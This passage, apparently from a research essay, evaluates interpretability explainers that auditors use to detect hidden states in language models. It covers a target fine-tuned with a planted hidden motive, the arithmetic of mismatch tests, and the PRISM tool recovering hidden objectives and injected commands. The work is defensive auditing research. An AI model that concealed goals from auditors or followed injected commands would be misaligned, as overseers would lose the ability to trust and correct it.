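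This is good evidence that the tool can help with this kind of target, but weaker evidence that it extracts the target's state. The autoencoder started as a copy of the fine-tuned target, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study. It could have recognised a recipe with chocolate and supplied the rest itself. However, the autoencoder for a later layer did not name the motive, though it presumably had the same knowledge, which counts against this explanation. Running the tool on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe would help settle this. An auditor who only needs a lead may not mind where it came from, so a tool can be useful even if it fails a strict mismatch test.

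Real audits are harder to interpret because they usually lack a text-only baseline. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt's most obvious cue, the word "vodka". These descriptions led the team to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

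Karvonen and colleagues later checked whether a language model could have guessed the causes in this and three other case studies from the autoencoder paper. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses. For every behaviour, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The descriptions might have hinted at the causes, since people who knew the answers wrote them. Still, the result suggests that auditors often need more help choosing between hypotheses than thinking of them, and CHIVE found no benefit from the tools in choosing between them.

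### Whether mismatch cases are representative

A developer might object that models mostly do what their prompts ask, so mismatch cases are rare and a test made up of them is weak evidence of how an explainer performs in ordinary use. The usual reply is that an explainer can add information only where the prompt and the model's state differ, because in ordinary cases reading the prompt is enough.

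Both points are right, and an example shows how they are compatible. Suppose the target departs from its stated task in 10 of 1,000 real cases, and the explainer performs as it did in the flight test, where it was right on 38% of mismatch cases and 92% of twins. It would identify about 4 of the 10 departures and be wrong on about 79 of the other 990 cases. If all of those 79 errors were false reports of a hidden criterion, fewer than one in twenty of its reports of a hidden criterion would be correct. Overall, the explainer would be right in about 915 cases. Someone who just read the prompt would be right in 990 but would find none of the departures.

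A mismatch test measures the two accuracies in this calculation. The twins matter as much as the mismatch cases because they show how often the tool raises false alarms. The test can't show how many departures to expect, and nobody has a good estimate of that number for the states that worry auditors most, since those are the hardest to detect.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the kind of mismatch. Planted states, such as Calder Air's special status, are usually absent from the prompt, while CHIVE's natural departures came from parts of the prompt that the target misread or gave too much weight. An explainer could be good at detecting concepts absent from the prompt and still not help with misreadings. A concealed goal is probably more like a planted state than a coding mistake, so planted cases remain relevant to audits, but natural cases are a better guide for everyday debugging.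 I would want results on both before recommending a tool for general use.

An explainer that only recovers text can still be useful, because the recovered text shows what the target took in, which may differ from what its prompt contains. In one of CHIVE's cases, a user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and those that only encode it. From this the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that the chatbot had to reply in natural language would not change the recommendation. Text recovery can also show an operator which instructions reached an agent, as PRISM does for hidden objectives and injected commands. Developers who offer a tool for these purposes should test how accurately it recovers text and not describe its output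 as the model's reasons.
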